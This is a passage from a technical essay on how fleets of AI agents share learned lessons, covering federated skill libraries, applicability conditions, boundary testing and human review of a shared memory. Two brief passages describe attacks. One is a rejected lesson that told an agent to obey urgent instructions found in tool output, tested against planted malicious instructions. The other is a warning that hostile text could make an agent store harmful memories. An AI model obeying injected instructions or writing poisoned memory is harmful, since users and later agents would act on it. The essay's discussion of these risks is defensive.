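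The comparison doesn't show how much of FedWorld's advantage comes from its labels. The version that pools rules after aligning them lacks both the labels and the local-first policy, and Hou did not test either one alone. Telling agents to prefer their own rules might have protected the minority almost as well. FedWorld did beat aligned pooling by 2.4 and 3.4 points on the gap-filling cases, which is some evidence for the labels because those cases have less local knowledge to protect.

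### When strict filtering is worth its cost

A filter that blocks harmful rules will also block some useful ones. Hou describes this trade-off with four quantities. Let p₊ be the fraction of cases that an agent gets wrong alone although another deployment has a correct rule that fits. Let p₋ be the fraction that it gets right alone but could get wrong by following a rule that doesn't fit. The filter withholds a fraction β of the useful rules and lets through a fraction α of the harmful ones. Sharing therefore corrects (1 − β)p₊ of all cases and spoils αp₋:

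net gain = (1 − β)p₊ − αp₋

A stricter filter has a lower α but usually a higher β. Comparing the net gains of two filters shows that the stricter one is better when

(α_loose − α_strict) × p₋ > (β_strict − β_loose) × p₊

The left side is the harm that the stricter filter prevents, and the right side is the benefit it gives up. Suppose the loose filter lets through 80% of harmful rules and withholds no useful ones, while the strict filter lets through 10% of harmful rules and withholds 10% of useful ones. The strict filter is better if 0.7p₋ > 0.1p₊, which means spoilable cases must be more than one-seventh as common as correctable ones. If spoiling an answer does ten times as much harm as correcting one does good, the threshold falls to one-seventieth.

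The formula assumes that every useful rule the filter admits corrects its case, and that harm comes only from rules that don't fit.

On τ-bench, FedWorld scored 0.8 points lower than aligned pooling when the deployment agreed with the majority and 11.1 points higher when it differed. As a rough estimate, FedWorld therefore scores higher on average if deployments differ from the majority in more than about 7% of such cases. The same calculation for ALFWorld gives 3%.

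### Dissenters the server hasn't counted

The contradiction threshold can let a shared rule override the few deployments known to contradict it. If 10 of 11 eligible deployments support a rule and one contradicts it, the contradiction rate is 9%, so the rule still counts as shared. The contradicting deployment is then protected only by the local-first policy, and only if it has a reliable rule of its own. On τ-bench, this could happen only with rules that apply to both shops and airlines. A retail rule has at most six eligible deployments, so one contradicting deployment is at least 17% of the total and blocks the shared label.

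A fixed percentage therefore gives each dissenter less influence as the fleet grows. Under a 10% limit, one dissenter can block a rule when fewer than ten deployments are eligible, but twenty dissenters in a fleet of two hundred cannot. That limit is also too lenient for costly mistakes, since the earlier example with costly refusals allowed only about one exception in 21 shops.

Deployments that the server has counted as contradicting the majority usually have their own local rule, because that rule is what registered as the contradiction. The majority's rule is more dangerous for deployments that differ from the majority but haven't met the case yet. Suppose seven of 11 deployments support a rule, one contradicts it and three have no relevant experience. The rule passes with 64% support and 9% contradiction, and the three deployments without experience will use it even if it is wrong for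 them.

If those three resemble the other eight, and the firm had no prior idea how common exceptions are, there is a 45% chance that at least one of them is an exception. That customer's agent would follow the wrong rule the first time the case came up. Every new customer faces the same risk because it starts with no rules.

In a large fleet, the support threshold can cause the opposite error. If 100 of 200 eligible shops support a rule and the other 100 haven't encountered the case, the rule's support is only 0.50. FedWorld won't label it as shared across the fleet, even though no shop has contradicted it. The firm could instead calculate both shares among only the shops that have encountered the case, and require a minimum number of such shops, with a higher minimum for riskier rules.

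### What FedWorld's rules leave out

Hou built the test deployments from chosen policies and household profiles, so the experiments show what happens when deployments conflict, but not how often such conflicts arise among a real firm's customers.

FedWorld also assumes that an action in a fully described state always has the same effect, which isn't true of payment requests. If about a quarter of timed-out refund requests fail in every shop, each shop will record both outcomes. The server could then wrongly conclude that the rule differs between shops.

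Another requirement is a controlled vocabulary for states, actions and effects. Somebody has to write it and include the differences that matter. If it has one term for "money returned to customer", store credit and refunds may look like the same effect. Hou leaves automatic learning of such abstractions to future work.

Many lessons are advice rather than predictions. "Post a summary in the ticket before closing it" may help the night shift, but the ticket closes either way, so a record of the ticket's state won't show the benefit. The firm still has to test such lessons by comparing results with and without the advice.

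### A separate answer for each deployment

Instead of assigning one label to a rule, a system can estimate how well each skill works in each deployment. Lin, Ji and Ji (2026), in *P-FedSkill*, start from a skill's success rate elsewhere and update it with local results:

local estimate = (8 × success rate elsewhere + local successes) / (8 + local attempts)

They then subtract one standard deviation, so that skills with little evidence score lower. This is partial pooling with a fixed strength, because results from elsewhere always count as much as eight local attempts.

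This gives the success rate from elsewhere too much weight when the rule is a local convention. If a store-credit skill succeeds 90% of the time elsewhere, a refund shop would need seven failures in a row before its estimate fell below 50%. In the marble model, an agent could be fairly sure of a shop's policy after one cancellation. The rate from elsewhere also pools attempts from all the other deployments, so a large shop can dominate it.

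The system adds a score for how closely a skill's description matches the deployment's tasks, and gives each deployment the top 60% of skills. A store-credit skill and a refund skill have nearly the same description, so any real difference in their ranking would have to come from their success rates. Both could still make the top 60%, because the system ranks skills without setting a minimum score.

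Lin and colleagues tested five deployments on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. When the deployments had different mixes of tasks, the reported percentages correspond to 63 of 83 tasks solved by their system, 53 by a system with one shared library, and 50 by agents without skills. However, they did not create conflicting policies for the same kind of task. This matters because, according to *Federated Agent Optimization*, other researchers found that agents trained jointly by reinforcement learning tolerated differences in their tasks but not in how their environments responded.

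*FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate skill library for each deployment. A server agent reads every deployment's proposed edits and adapts them for each library. When in doubt, it prefers the deployment's own edit to one that succeeded elsewhere, much as FedWorld's local-first policy does. Across five groups of tasks, separate libraries raised success rates by 9.8 to 12.2 percentage points over a single shared skill per group, which is four to five more tasks out of 41 for each deployment. These deployments used different models, so the result is only weak evidence about different local rules.

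One of their failures does involve a local convention. Agents had to compare two sets of records and report the changes under field names that varied by type of work. The server gave one agent a table of field names that another deployment had written for shops and schools. The table had no entry for data-centre hardware, and when a task on that subject arrived, the agent used a generic name, "removed_ids", instead of the required "decommissioned_servers". An agent that had never received the table read the right name in the request and passed. The shared table did harm by drawing the first agent's attention away from the request.

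Sometimes the firm can avoid choosing between the majority's answer and the minority's by sharing only what they have in common. In the system that Hu and colleagues built, a shared procedure lists which user preferences an agent should look up, and the agent gets the values from its own user's memory. Adding these procedures raised average success on delivery, shopping and travel tasks by about one to two and a half points across four models. For cancellations, the shared lesson would be "check whether this shop gives store credit or a refund". That lesson suits all two hundred shops, as long as each shop's agent can look up the answer.

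### No deployment worse off than alone

*Federated Agent Optimization* proposes a minimum standard for any such system, known as the participation condition. For every deployment k,

performance of k's agent with sharing − performance of k's agent without sharing ≥ 0

"Without sharing" refers to the agent k would have had if it had kept learning only from its own work. This is a stricter comparison than one with the agent k started with. Sharing the store-credit lesson with every shop would fail this condition even if it raised the fleet's average, because the refund shops would do worse.

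The condition applies to a deployment's average over its own tasks, so some tasks can still get worse. In the experiment with the table of field names, the affected agent's overall success rate rose from 38.6% to 44.0%, although it solved one fewer of the eight record-comparison tasks.

To enforce the condition, the paper proposes a gate that each deployment runs on its own validation tasks. The gate tries shared lessons one at a time and keeps a lesson only if the measured gain is at least 2e, where

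e = √{[(m + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/η)] / (2n)}

Here m is the number of lessons, n is the number of validation tasks and η is the acceptable chance of failure. Every measured score is likely to be within e of the true one. The scores before and after adding a lesson could each be off by e in opposite directions, so a measured gain of 2e means that the lesson did no harm on average. The error bound e grows with m because the guarantee has to cover every combination of lessons the gate might reach, and ten lessons have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations.

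With ten lessons, 1,000 validation tasks and a 5% chance of failure, this guarantee requires each lesson to raise the measured score by at least 14.6 points. Lowering that requirement to 5 points would take about 8,500 tasks. Few single lessons help that much, and the 65 lessons that Edy and colleagues' agent used on AppWorld added only 15.9 points in total.

The paper suggests filtering the lessons first or testing them in batches. If a shop tests all its candidates as one batch, 1,000 tasks are enough to accept a gain of 9.4 points, but a bad lesson can be accepted along with the good ones. The formula assumes the worst possible spread of results, so a test based on the actual spread could often use fewer tasks.

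A new shop with only 100 validation tasks would need a gain of about 30 points to accept even one lesson or batch. The gate would protect it mainly by rejecting what other shops have learned, even though new shops benefit most from sharing.

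## Attaching conditions to a lesson and testing them

Few shops can run thousands of validation tasks to decide which lessons to accept. The firm can spare them much of this work by recording when each lesson applies. It can then offer the store-credit lesson to all two hundred shops without deciding whether the lesson is general, as long as agents use it only in shops that give store credit.

### From tags to conditions

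The simplest record is a context tag, which labels the setting a lesson came from, such as the repository (the codebase an agent worked in), tool version, customer or industry. A program can compare tags with an agent's current deployment without calling a model, and the firm probably already has most of this information in its customer database. A lesson about an order system could carry the tag "version 4" and go only to shops that run that version.

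But a tag records where a lesson arose, which may have nothing to do with why it works. Suppose the store-credit lesson comes from a clothes shop. If the firm limits it to clothes shops, the lesson will be applied to some that give refunds, where it is wrong, and won't be applied to bookshops that give store credit, where it is right.

An applicability condition is a stated, checkable circumstance in which an agent should or should not use a lesson. "The shop's policy gives store credit for shipped orders" is a better condition than "clothes shop" because it is based on the reason the lesson works. It is also more reliable when policies change, since a tag with the shop's name would still match after the shop started giving refunds.

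A condition that the agent can't check may be worse than no condition. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Hao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had learned to drop a ball at its target only if it was carrying the ball and the target was "reachable and valid". The agent got no information from the simulation about which locations were valid, so it kept picking up and dropping the same ball, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.50. Deleting the condition about the target brought the score back to 0.75.

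Symbolic AI researchers, who represent knowledge as logical statements, worked on this problem decades ago. In *Notes on Formalizing Context* (1993), John McCarthy proposed writing ist(c, p) for "statement p is true in context c". For example, "Holmes is a detective" is true in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories. Separate "lifting" rules specify when a statement that is true in one context carries over to another. Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down common-sense knowledge, grouped statements that share assumptions into microtheories. Two microtheories can contradict each other, and a specialised one can inherit statements from a more general one. A fleet could organise its lessons in the same way, with a pharmacy collection that inherits from a retail collection. But people wrote Cyc's assumptions by hand, whereas a fleet has to discover most of its own from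 its agents' records.

*AutoGuide* (2024) brought contexts to language-model agents by tying each guideline to a described situation and giving the agent only the guidelines for its current situation. In one comparison it scored 47.1%, while ExpeL, an earlier method without contexts, scored 21.8%. ExpeL's agent often applied the wrong guideline. Some of AutoGuide's advantage may come from giving the agent less text to read, as with HASTE's tiers.

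### Checking conditions before use

*EmbodiExp* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for simulated household robots that checks a lesson's conditions every time a robot might use the lesson. Each lesson has four parts: a subgoal (such as picking up a hammer), the requirements for using the lesson, the advice, and the outcome that shows the subgoal is complete.

For each subgoal, a program finds the three most similar lessons. A model then compares their requirements with what the robot has observed and marks each requirement as supported, contradicted or unknown. Any contradicted or unknown requirement rules a lesson out. The robot uses the most similar lesson that remains, or acts without one if none remains.

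A support agent would benefit from treating contradicted requirements differently from unknown ones. For example, a lesson might apply only if the shop gives store credit. If the shop gives refunds instead, the requirement is contradicted and the agent should drop the lesson. If the agent hasn't read the shop's policy, the requirement is unknown, and the agent can read the policy to find out. Gu and colleagues' system repeats the check as the task goes on, so a robot can later use a lesson it ruled out at first.

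They tested the system on 300 household tasks, 50 of which needed long sequences of actions:

| Version | All tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 50.0% | 40% |
| Most similar lesson, no checks | 58.3% | 46% |
| Requirement checks only | 64.3% | 58% |
| Outcome checks only | 56.7% | 40% |
| Both checks | 68.0% | 70% |

Checking requirements added 18 solved tasks. Checking outcomes, to confirm that a lesson had achieved its purpose, helped only alongside the requirement checks. With both checks, the robot solved 62 tasks that it had failed without lessons and failed 8 that it had solved without them. The checks roughly doubled the amount of text the model processed. All the lessons came from the same simulator as the test tasks, so the requirements mostly concerned the state of a room, such as whether the robot was holding an object, rather than rules that differ between households.

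Li (2026), in *CAVE-Mem*, makes working without the lesson the default. The system answers questions about long records, such as months of conversation, and it first finds an answer without using any lessons. A lesson can change this answer only if it passes four checks:

- The lesson suits the type of record, which can be a conversation, a collection of facts or a story.
- The new answer has the form that the question calls for, such as a date or a reason.
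- No veto applies. For example, one veto blocks a change from a full date to just the year.
- Lessons of this type have improved answers about other conversations.

Otherwise the system abstains, which here means keeping its original answer. Li gives several examples of relevant advice that does harm. "Prefer a concise answer" helps when someone asks where an event took place, but can remove part of the explanation when someone asks why. "Use the latest event" helps with questions about the present but misleads on questions about a particular date.

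On 1,388 questions about long conversations, the system scored 60.35 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, versus 54.50 for the best alternative. The largest improvement came from correcting the form of answers, so the total improvement doesn't measure how much the conditions contributed. On questions about stories, the system changed only 16 of 300 answers, and its score rose from 38.73 to 39.37.

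Li designed these checks for question answering, and a support fleet would need its own. The last check would not be enough by itself, because the store-credit lesson improves answers in most other shops and so would pass in a refund shop too. Only a condition about the shop's policy would stop it there.

### Adding exceptions after failures

Gu and colleagues' system takes a lesson's requirements from the attempt that produced it, and one attempt may not reveal every condition that matters. Hao and colleagues' method, boundary learning, therefore keeps revising a lesson's conditions as agents use the lesson.

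In one system, agents work in teams, and each lesson belongs to one role in the team and states when to use it and when to avoid it. To test a lesson after a task, the system reruns the task twice, once with only that lesson and once with no lessons. If the lesson lowered the score, a model decides whether the lesson's conditions covered the situation. If they didn't, the system leaves the advice unchanged and adds an exception, provided the model can name one. If they did, the model looks for a fault in the advice, and the system tests any correction on earlier tasks.

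In one case, a critic agent had learned to keep only the credited director when a film listed several. Its team then had to name the composer of *Step Across the Border*. Without the lesson, the critic accepted the correct answer, Fred Frith. With it, the critic treated the question as one about directors and rejected the answer. The system concluded that the lesson didn't apply to this question but kept it, and it later helped with questions about directors.

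The system requires more evidence to widen a lesson than to restrict it. It can add an exception after one harmful use, but it adds new situations to the "use" list only after the lesson has helped on at least two different tasks. This caution makes sense for a fleet, though the two tasks should come from different shops.

Exceptions can also be too broad. If a model responded to one wrong refusal by adding the exception "avoid when a customer cancels", the store-credit lesson would be useless everywhere. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't recover from this, because it never removes a condition and exceptions always take priority.

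The measured benefit of the conditions is small. When the researchers hid them and also let agents use lessons from other roles, the score fell from 29.15 to 27.40 on planning problems and from 81.35 to 80.20 on coding problems. They ran each version once, and there were only 60 planning problems.

The memory as a whole also helps less than the main results suggest. For one type of team, those results show gains of about 13 points in both planning and coding, but the scores without memory come from another paper. When Hao and colleagues ran the same type of team without lessons, it scored much higher than the borrowed scores, so the gains were only about 2.7 points in planning and 0.9 in coding.

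### Looking for failures before storing a lesson

Boundary learning finds an exception only after a lesson has done harm. The system in *When Should Agents Remember?* looks for such failures before it stores the lesson. A model first rewrites the lesson in four parts: a condition, a behaviour, an expected effect and a program that can check the result. For example, if a customer wants a round trip and has given both dates, the agent should select "round trip" and enter both dates before searching. The expected effect is a search that includes both dates, and the program checks the booking database.

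The system then collects 40 tasks on which to test the lesson:

- **Eight near tasks** meet the condition but differ from the original task in their details. The lesson should help with these.
- **Sixteen boundary tasks** are likely to expose a lesson that is too broad. Some barely meet the condition or barely miss it, and others look similar to the original task but call for different behaviour.
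- **Sixteen earlier successes** are tasks that the agent can already do. They show whether the lesson damages existing abilities.

The tasks come from the agent's past work, altered versions of the original task, and a model that generates new ones. The system uses only tasks that a program can score.

The agent attempts each task with and without the lesson. The lesson enters the store only if it raises the average score on the near tasks by at least 3 points, fails on no more than 5% of the boundary tasks, and lowers the average score on the earlier successes by no more than 1 point. It fails a boundary task if the score drops or the expected effect doesn't appear. There are 16 boundary tasks, so the lesson has to pass them all, because one failure would be 6.25%.

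If a lesson helps with the near tasks but fails another test, the system tries to narrow its condition. It looks for a condition with a low value of

share of passing tasks excluded + share of failing tasks still included

A value of zero would mean the new condition separates the two groups perfectly. The system also prefers simpler conditions. It narrows each lesson at most once and then tests the new version on new tasks.

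One lesson was to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". It raised the score on near tasks by 10.4 points, but the agent failed 3 of the 16 boundary tasks, and its score on tasks it had previously passed fell by 2.7 points. The agent also edited the event when the user wanted to create a second event, cancel an event or change only a reminder. A narrower version of the lesson applies only if exactly one event matches and the user explicitly asks to change its time. With this version, the agent passed every boundary task and the score still rose by 7.6 points, about three-quarters of the original gain.

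Another lesson told the agent to follow urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request. This made some tasks quicker, but the agent failed 5 of 16 boundary tasks, some of which contained planted malicious instructions. The system rejected the lesson because no simple condition separated the safe cases from the dangerous ones.

In one run, the system accepted 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected another 101 that had improved results on the near tasks enough to qualify. On average, these lessons had failed 23% of their boundary tasks. A firm that tested lessons only on tasks like the original would have accepted them.

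The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time. A harmful lesson here is one that the system stored but that lowered scores on tasks kept aside for checking:

| Version | AppWorld score | Boundary failures | Harmful lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 78.8 | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| No boundary tasks | 75.8 | 18.6% | 10.6% |
| No narrowing | 75.4 | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| A model judges results | 74.1 | 13.8% | 9.4% |
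| Lessons as free text | 72.9 | 16.7% | 11.3% |

Without boundary tasks, the share of harmful lessons nearly tripled. Narrowing improved safety less, but it added 3.4 points on AppWorld, probably because the system could keep useful lessons that it would otherwise have rejected. Free-text lessons performed worst. This supports stating conditions explicitly, although the free-text lessons also lacked an expected effect and a program to check it.

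However, a lesson that passes all sixteen tasks could still fail on up to 17% of similar tasks, at 95% confidence. The pessimistic estimates described earlier would account for this, but the paper uses them in its theoretical guarantee, while its experiments used the measured rates. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, a firm would need 59 boundary tasks without a failure, the same number as in the earlier calculation about agreeing shops.

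The system also monitors each lesson after storing it. If a lesson has too often failed to have its expected effect in recent uses, the system stops giving it to agents. Without this monitoring, the share of harmful lessons rose from 3.6% to 6.5%.

### The store-credit lesson, step by step

Suppose the firm puts the rule "A cancelled order that has shipped earns store credit" through this process. It first needs a program that checks for the right outcome in each shop. A program that only looked for credit on the customer's account would pass the lesson in a shop that gives refunds instead, even though credit is the wrong outcome there.

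The near tasks are eight cancellations from the shop where the lesson arose. As in the earlier example, the lesson raises accuracy there from 80% to 95%. This 15-point gain is well above the 3 points required.

The result now depends on where the boundary tasks come from. If all sixteen are ordinary cancellations in the original shop, the lesson will probably pass. Suppose instead that twelve come from that shop, including two that involve parcels the carrier lost, and four come from refund shops. The lesson fails on the two lost parcels, because the original shop refunds those, and on all four tasks from the refund shops.

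The firm can deal with lost parcels by adding an exception. The refund shops are harder, because several conditions might separate them from the original shop. If that shop sells clothes and the four refund shops all sell electronics, "the shop sells clothes" fits the results as well as "the shop's policy gives store credit". This is Goodman's problem again, and more tasks from the same five shops won't solve it. The firm needs a clothes shop that gives refunds or an electronics shop that gives credit. After testing one, it could store this version:

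| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Use when | A customer cancels a shipped order and the shop's current policy gives store credit |
| Avoid when | The carrier lost the parcel |
| Do | Give store credit and tell the customer |
| Check | The order record shows the outcome that the shop's policy requires |

This lesson is much safer to share but less useful than it looks. An agent that has read the policy to check the condition already knows what to do, so the lesson mainly serves as a reminder to read the policy. A condition is more useful when it is easier to check than the answer itself. One example is whether a payment system recognises duplicate requests.

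### Where conditions fall short

A lesson may depend on a condition that has never varied in the fleet's experience. In the earlier example of an all-American fleet, no test on the fleet's own tasks could reveal that the lesson about dates depends on the country. McCarthy called a similar difficulty the qualification problem. A rowing boat can take people across a river only if it has oars, doesn't leak, and so on, and nobody can list every requirement in advance.

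A firm can make progress without a complete list, though. Language models are trained on text that covers how different countries write dates, so one could suggest the condition before the first British shop signs up. Gu and colleagues already use a model to review each new lesson for missing conditions. The firm can also record the range of shops in which it tested a lesson and treat whether the lesson holds outside that range as unknown.

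Lessons can also collect so many tags that each fits only one place. Five industries, four order systems, three software versions and two countries give 120 combinations, so a fleet of two hundred shops would average fewer than two per combination. A lesson that carries all four tags will rarely reach another shop. The remedy is to remove each condition and restore it only if the failures return. The preference for simpler conditions in *When Should Agents Remember?* serves the same purpose, while Hao and colleagues' exceptions can only accumulate.

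A correct condition doesn't help if the agent ignores it. In Hu and colleagues' study, agents sometimes followed other users' preferences despite labels naming the owner, and Zhang and Lin propose testing whether explicit conditions prevent this. Hao and colleagues show the agent both the lesson and its conditions and let it decide. Gu and colleagues withhold the lesson unless its conditions hold, which is safer because an agent can't follow advice it hasn't seen. But a model that checks the conditions can also get them wrong. For facts such as the country or the software version, the firm can avoid this by having a program look them up.

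Boundary tests cover only the differences that a person or model thought to include. *When Should Agents Remember?* acknowledges that its statistical guarantee holds only for the kinds of tasks its system generates. If the tests leave out kinds of cases that make up 10% of the boundary cases in real use, the true failure rate could exceed the guaranteed limit by up to 10 percentage points.

Testing a lesson on real tasks from randomly chosen shops can reveal differences that nobody imagined, but it will still miss some rare exceptions. If only 2% of shops differ, a random sample of sixteen will include none of them 72% of the time, and monitoring will then detect the problem only after a customer has received the wrong answer. Some exceptions, such as a shop owner's habit of giving regular customers a refund, don't appear in any task or written policy, and the firm can learn about them only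 by asking the people who work there.

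## Human review of what gets shared

People who work in a shop can often explain why it does things a certain way, and agents' records may leave that explanation out. Someone who reviews a lesson before other shops receive it can use the explanation to help decide which of them it suits. But reviewing takes time, and a large fleet may produce more lessons than people can read.

### What a reviewer can add

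Neither the wording of the ticket-summary lesson nor the records of its shop show why agents should post summaries. The shop's manager could probably explain it in a minute, and each possible answer suggests a different scope:

| Why the shop wants summaries | Where to share the lesson |
|---|---|
| The night shift reads them | Shops that pass cases between shifts |
| The ticket software requires one | Shops with the same software |
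| The manager likes them | Nowhere else |

The firm can turn the first two reasons into applicability conditions and test them. The manager could be mistaken, since people sometimes keep a practice after the reason for it is gone. It may help to ask what happened the last time somebody closed a ticket without a summary.

However, a person who knows only one shop may not realise that its practice is unusual. An owner who has always given store credit may assume that every shop does. People can also underestimate how widely a lesson applies. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) quotes a satellite project manager who didn't submit lessons to the agency's database because they "would not be useful for any other project". The manager may have been right, but other projects couldn't check without seeing the lessons.

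A central reviewer at the support firm has the opposite problem. They can see that fifty shops give refunds but, without knowing about the night shift, might dismiss the ticket summaries as needless paperwork. The firm therefore needs both someone in the shop, who can give the reason for a practice, and the central reviewer, who can find out which other shops share that reason.

### What current systems let people check

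Review works only if agents can't change the shared store on their own. In Anthropic's service for running agents, a memory store is a collection of text files that agents read and edit. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of an organisation-wide store that agents can only read and a store for each user that they can also edit. The support firm could do the same for its shops, so that a lesson reaches the shared store only when a person or a separate program puts it there.

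Agents can edit a memory store by default, so developers have to choose to prevent it. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* warns that malicious text in a web page or a user's message could lead an agent with edit access to store harmful content, which later agents would trust. Anthropic's service saves a version of a memory at every change and records which session each agent's change came from, so a reviewer can trace a lesson to its source. To undo a change, somebody has to copy the old text back. The service may delete older versions after 30 days, so a firm should export the history if it might need to trace or undo a bad lesson months later.

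Anthropic's "dreaming" process, which reorganises memories, gives people more to inspect. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, each run reads one memory store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store and leaves the original unchanged. A person can compare the two stores, read a transcript of the run, edit the new store, and decide whether to use it. Review is optional here too, since Anthropic also offers automatic updates.

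The comparison with the original store matters especially for a fleet, because dreaming replaces contradicted entries with the latest value. That is correct when one shop changes its returns policy. But if the sessions come from one shop that gives store credit and another that gives refunds, the process might keep only one policy even though both are current. A reviewer who read only the new store would see a clear rule and no sign of the disagreement. Running the process separately for each shop would avoid this but would miss patterns across shops.

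Other makers give people rules for deciding what to share. *Shared versus project scope*, a guide from the agent company Sema4, advises keeping a lesson in its project until a second project needs it. It warns that a rule for the bills a company has to pay could do harm if applied to the bills it sends out. The product has no button for promoting a lesson, so a person writes it again in the shared area and deletes the original, and a log records both steps. Writing it again gives the person a chance to reconsider the wording, but a second project's need for a rule about cancellations doesn't show that it needs the same rule.

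BaseCoat's *Memory Triage* sets out a stricter procedure. BaseCoat is a practitioners' project that shares instructions and lessons between software teams, and its reviewers apply four tests:

- The lesson contains no internal names or tools.
- Another team would find it useful.
- It has held for at least three sprints (work periods of a few weeks) or come from at least two independent sources.
- A team would act differently because of it.

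Reviewers debate doubtful cases, and they hold a meeting if a new lesson contradicts a shared one. In one case, the lesson was to wait 90 seconds after a service refuses requests because it has received too many. The reviewers shared the advice to wait and run fewer agents at once, but kept the 90-second figure local.

The third test is weak evidence of scope because a lesson can pass it without being tried outside its original team. The store-credit lesson contains no names, changes what agents do, and would hold for three sprints in its own shop. Only the second test could screen it out, and the reviewer would have to apply that test without evidence from other shops. Requiring two independent sources every time would be better, though a popular convention could still pass.

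These procedures mostly concern how a lesson enters the shared store. Team Memory, which the Chinese technology company Tencent launched as a test version in August 2026, raised questions about what happens afterwards. New items are private until somebody shares them. Tencent's announcement, published by AAP as *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days*, describes colleagues reviewing a developer's troubleshooting skill before other people and agents use it.

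Kerner (2026), in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, found nothing in Tencent's documentation about how to correct a wrong fact that other agents have already used, or how to resolve conflicting memories. Practitioners raised both problems within hours of the launch. One asked whose memory takes precedence when two colleagues' agents record contradictory facts about the same part of a program.

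When two memories in a fleet conflict, both may be right, each in its own shop. If one is wrong, correcting the shared entry may not be enough, because agents may have already acted on it or copied it into their local memory. Team Memory keeps a usage history for each item, which could help a firm work out which shops to check.

At least one system in production requires a person to approve every memory before it guides later work. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that run experiments to improve recommendation models. After an experiment, an agent proposes a memory if it decides it has learned something reusable. The agents completed 636 experiments in about 25 days, so a small team could probably read every proposal. Agents also have to adapt and test a finding from one business setting before relying on it in another.

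### How well reviewers agree

There is little evidence on how reliably people judge whether a memory should be shared. The most relevant figures come from Qi and colleagues, who had two reviewers separately label the 133 memories from public coding agents as safe to promote automatically, unsafe, or in need of further review. Each reviewer saw the proposed memory, its supporting evidence and any counterevidence. They chose the same label for 78 memories, or 58.6%. The paper doesn't identify the reviewers or explain how well they knew the codebases.

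Some of this agreement would have happened by chance. If two people each reject most candidates, they will often reject the same ones even if they choose at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewers' kappa was 0.208, which implies that they would have agreed on about 48% of the memories, or 64 of the 133, by chance. They agreed on about 14 more than that, out of a possible 69.

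This is low, but the disagreements were less dangerous than they might seem. Most were about whether to reject a suspicious memory or send it for further review, and the two reviewers never agreed that a memory was safe. After resolving the 55 disagreements, Qi and colleagues rejected 114 memories and sent 19 for further review. Their rules for resolving disagreements favoured the narrowest safe label, which made approval less likely. Two people had already examined the evidence for each of the 19, so human review doesn't always produce a decision.

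People agree much more often about what happened in a single episode. In *Hippo* (2026), two annotators reviewed 200 attempts at website tasks that had passed an automatic check and judged whether each success was genuine or lucky. They disagreed on only five. An AI judge matched their verdict in 183 of the 194 cases where the two people agreed on a clear answer. Judging a single attempt is easier than judging scope because the record of the attempt contains the evidence.

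Improving the written rules may not be enough to make reviewers agree. For *DyadMem* (2026), people labelled memories to build a benchmark of how agents work with users. Whether to keep a memory often depended on the surrounding conversation in ways the written rules didn't cover. For ambiguous cases, the annotators and researchers read the original conversation together. People reviewing a fleet's lessons will probably also need to see the episode behind a lesson, which takes longer than reading one sentence.

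Review can also miss lessons that agents never propose. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), two reviewers checked an agent's findings about the impact of scholars' research. Their agreement was fair to moderate, and sometimes one edited a finding that the other rejected. They added no findings, so their review couldn't reveal what the agent had missed. Similarly, if a shop's agent never proposes sharing the confirmation lesson, the central reviewer won't know that other shops are missing it.

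Even reviewers who agree perfectly can be wrong about a lesson's scope, because they may share the same false belief about what other shops do. The firm could check their accuracy by having them judge lessons it has already tested in other shops, without telling them the results.

### NASA's lessons-learned database

NASA has collected lessons from its projects in a shared database since the 1990s, and people review each one. Under its written procedure from 2005, each centre had a committee that checked lessons, with help from an expert if necessary, and a manager at headquarters reviewed them before they entered the database.

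GAO's *NASA* (2002), an earlier report by the audit agency of the US Congress, found that a similar two-stage review had not made the database very useful. Reviewers screened lessons for relevance and sensitive information on arrival, but nobody checked them again, and they stayed there indefinitely. In a survey of project managers, 53% said they found lessons useful less than a quarter of the time. One complained of having to search through irrelevant lessons to find a few "jewels". A reviewer can approve a sound lesson without knowing which later projects it will suit, so readers still need a way to find the lessons that apply to them.

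Ten years later, the NASA Office of Inspector General found that many centres were not following the procedure. Five of the ten didn't use a committee to prepare lessons for headquarters. The agency added only 265 lessons from 2005 to 2010, and 78 of these were Space Shuttle lessons from one centre in a single year. Of 28 project managers surveyed, 12 had contributed lessons and 16 had used the database, but only six described it as useful. One said the search found nothing helpful but let the team say it had "checked this box".

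NASA's managers had little time to write lessons, and some feared that admitting a mistake would harm their careers. Neither problem applies to agents, which need very little time or money to write a lesson. A fleet could therefore easily produce more lessons than the available people can review.

### How much a fleet can review

Suppose agents in each of the support firm's two hundred shops write 20 new lessons a week, or 4,000 in total. One NASA official told GAO that it took about two weeks to review the database, which then held just over 900 lessons. If that was one person working full time, each lesson took a little over five minutes. At that speed, the firm would need nine full-time reviewers. If they also read the episode and contacted the shop, each lesson might take half an hour, and the firm would need fifty.

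A program could decide the clearer cases and send only the rest to people. The table applies the results from Qi and colleagues' 120 labelled memories to the firm's 4,000 lessons:

| Rule | Lessons to review each week | Reviewers at 5 minutes each | Reviewers at 30 minutes each | Unsafe lessons shared without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 4,000 | 9 | 50 | 0 |
| GovMem | 2,770 | 6 | 35 | 33 |
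| Review all dependent evidence | 1,970 | 4 | 25 | 67 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 1,500 | 3 | 19 | 233 |

These figures are rough, because the 120 memories came from one research project and GovMem's estimate is based on a single unsafe memory. But they suggest that sending only uncertain lessons to human reviewers would reduce their work by about a third to two-thirds, which still leaves a lot.

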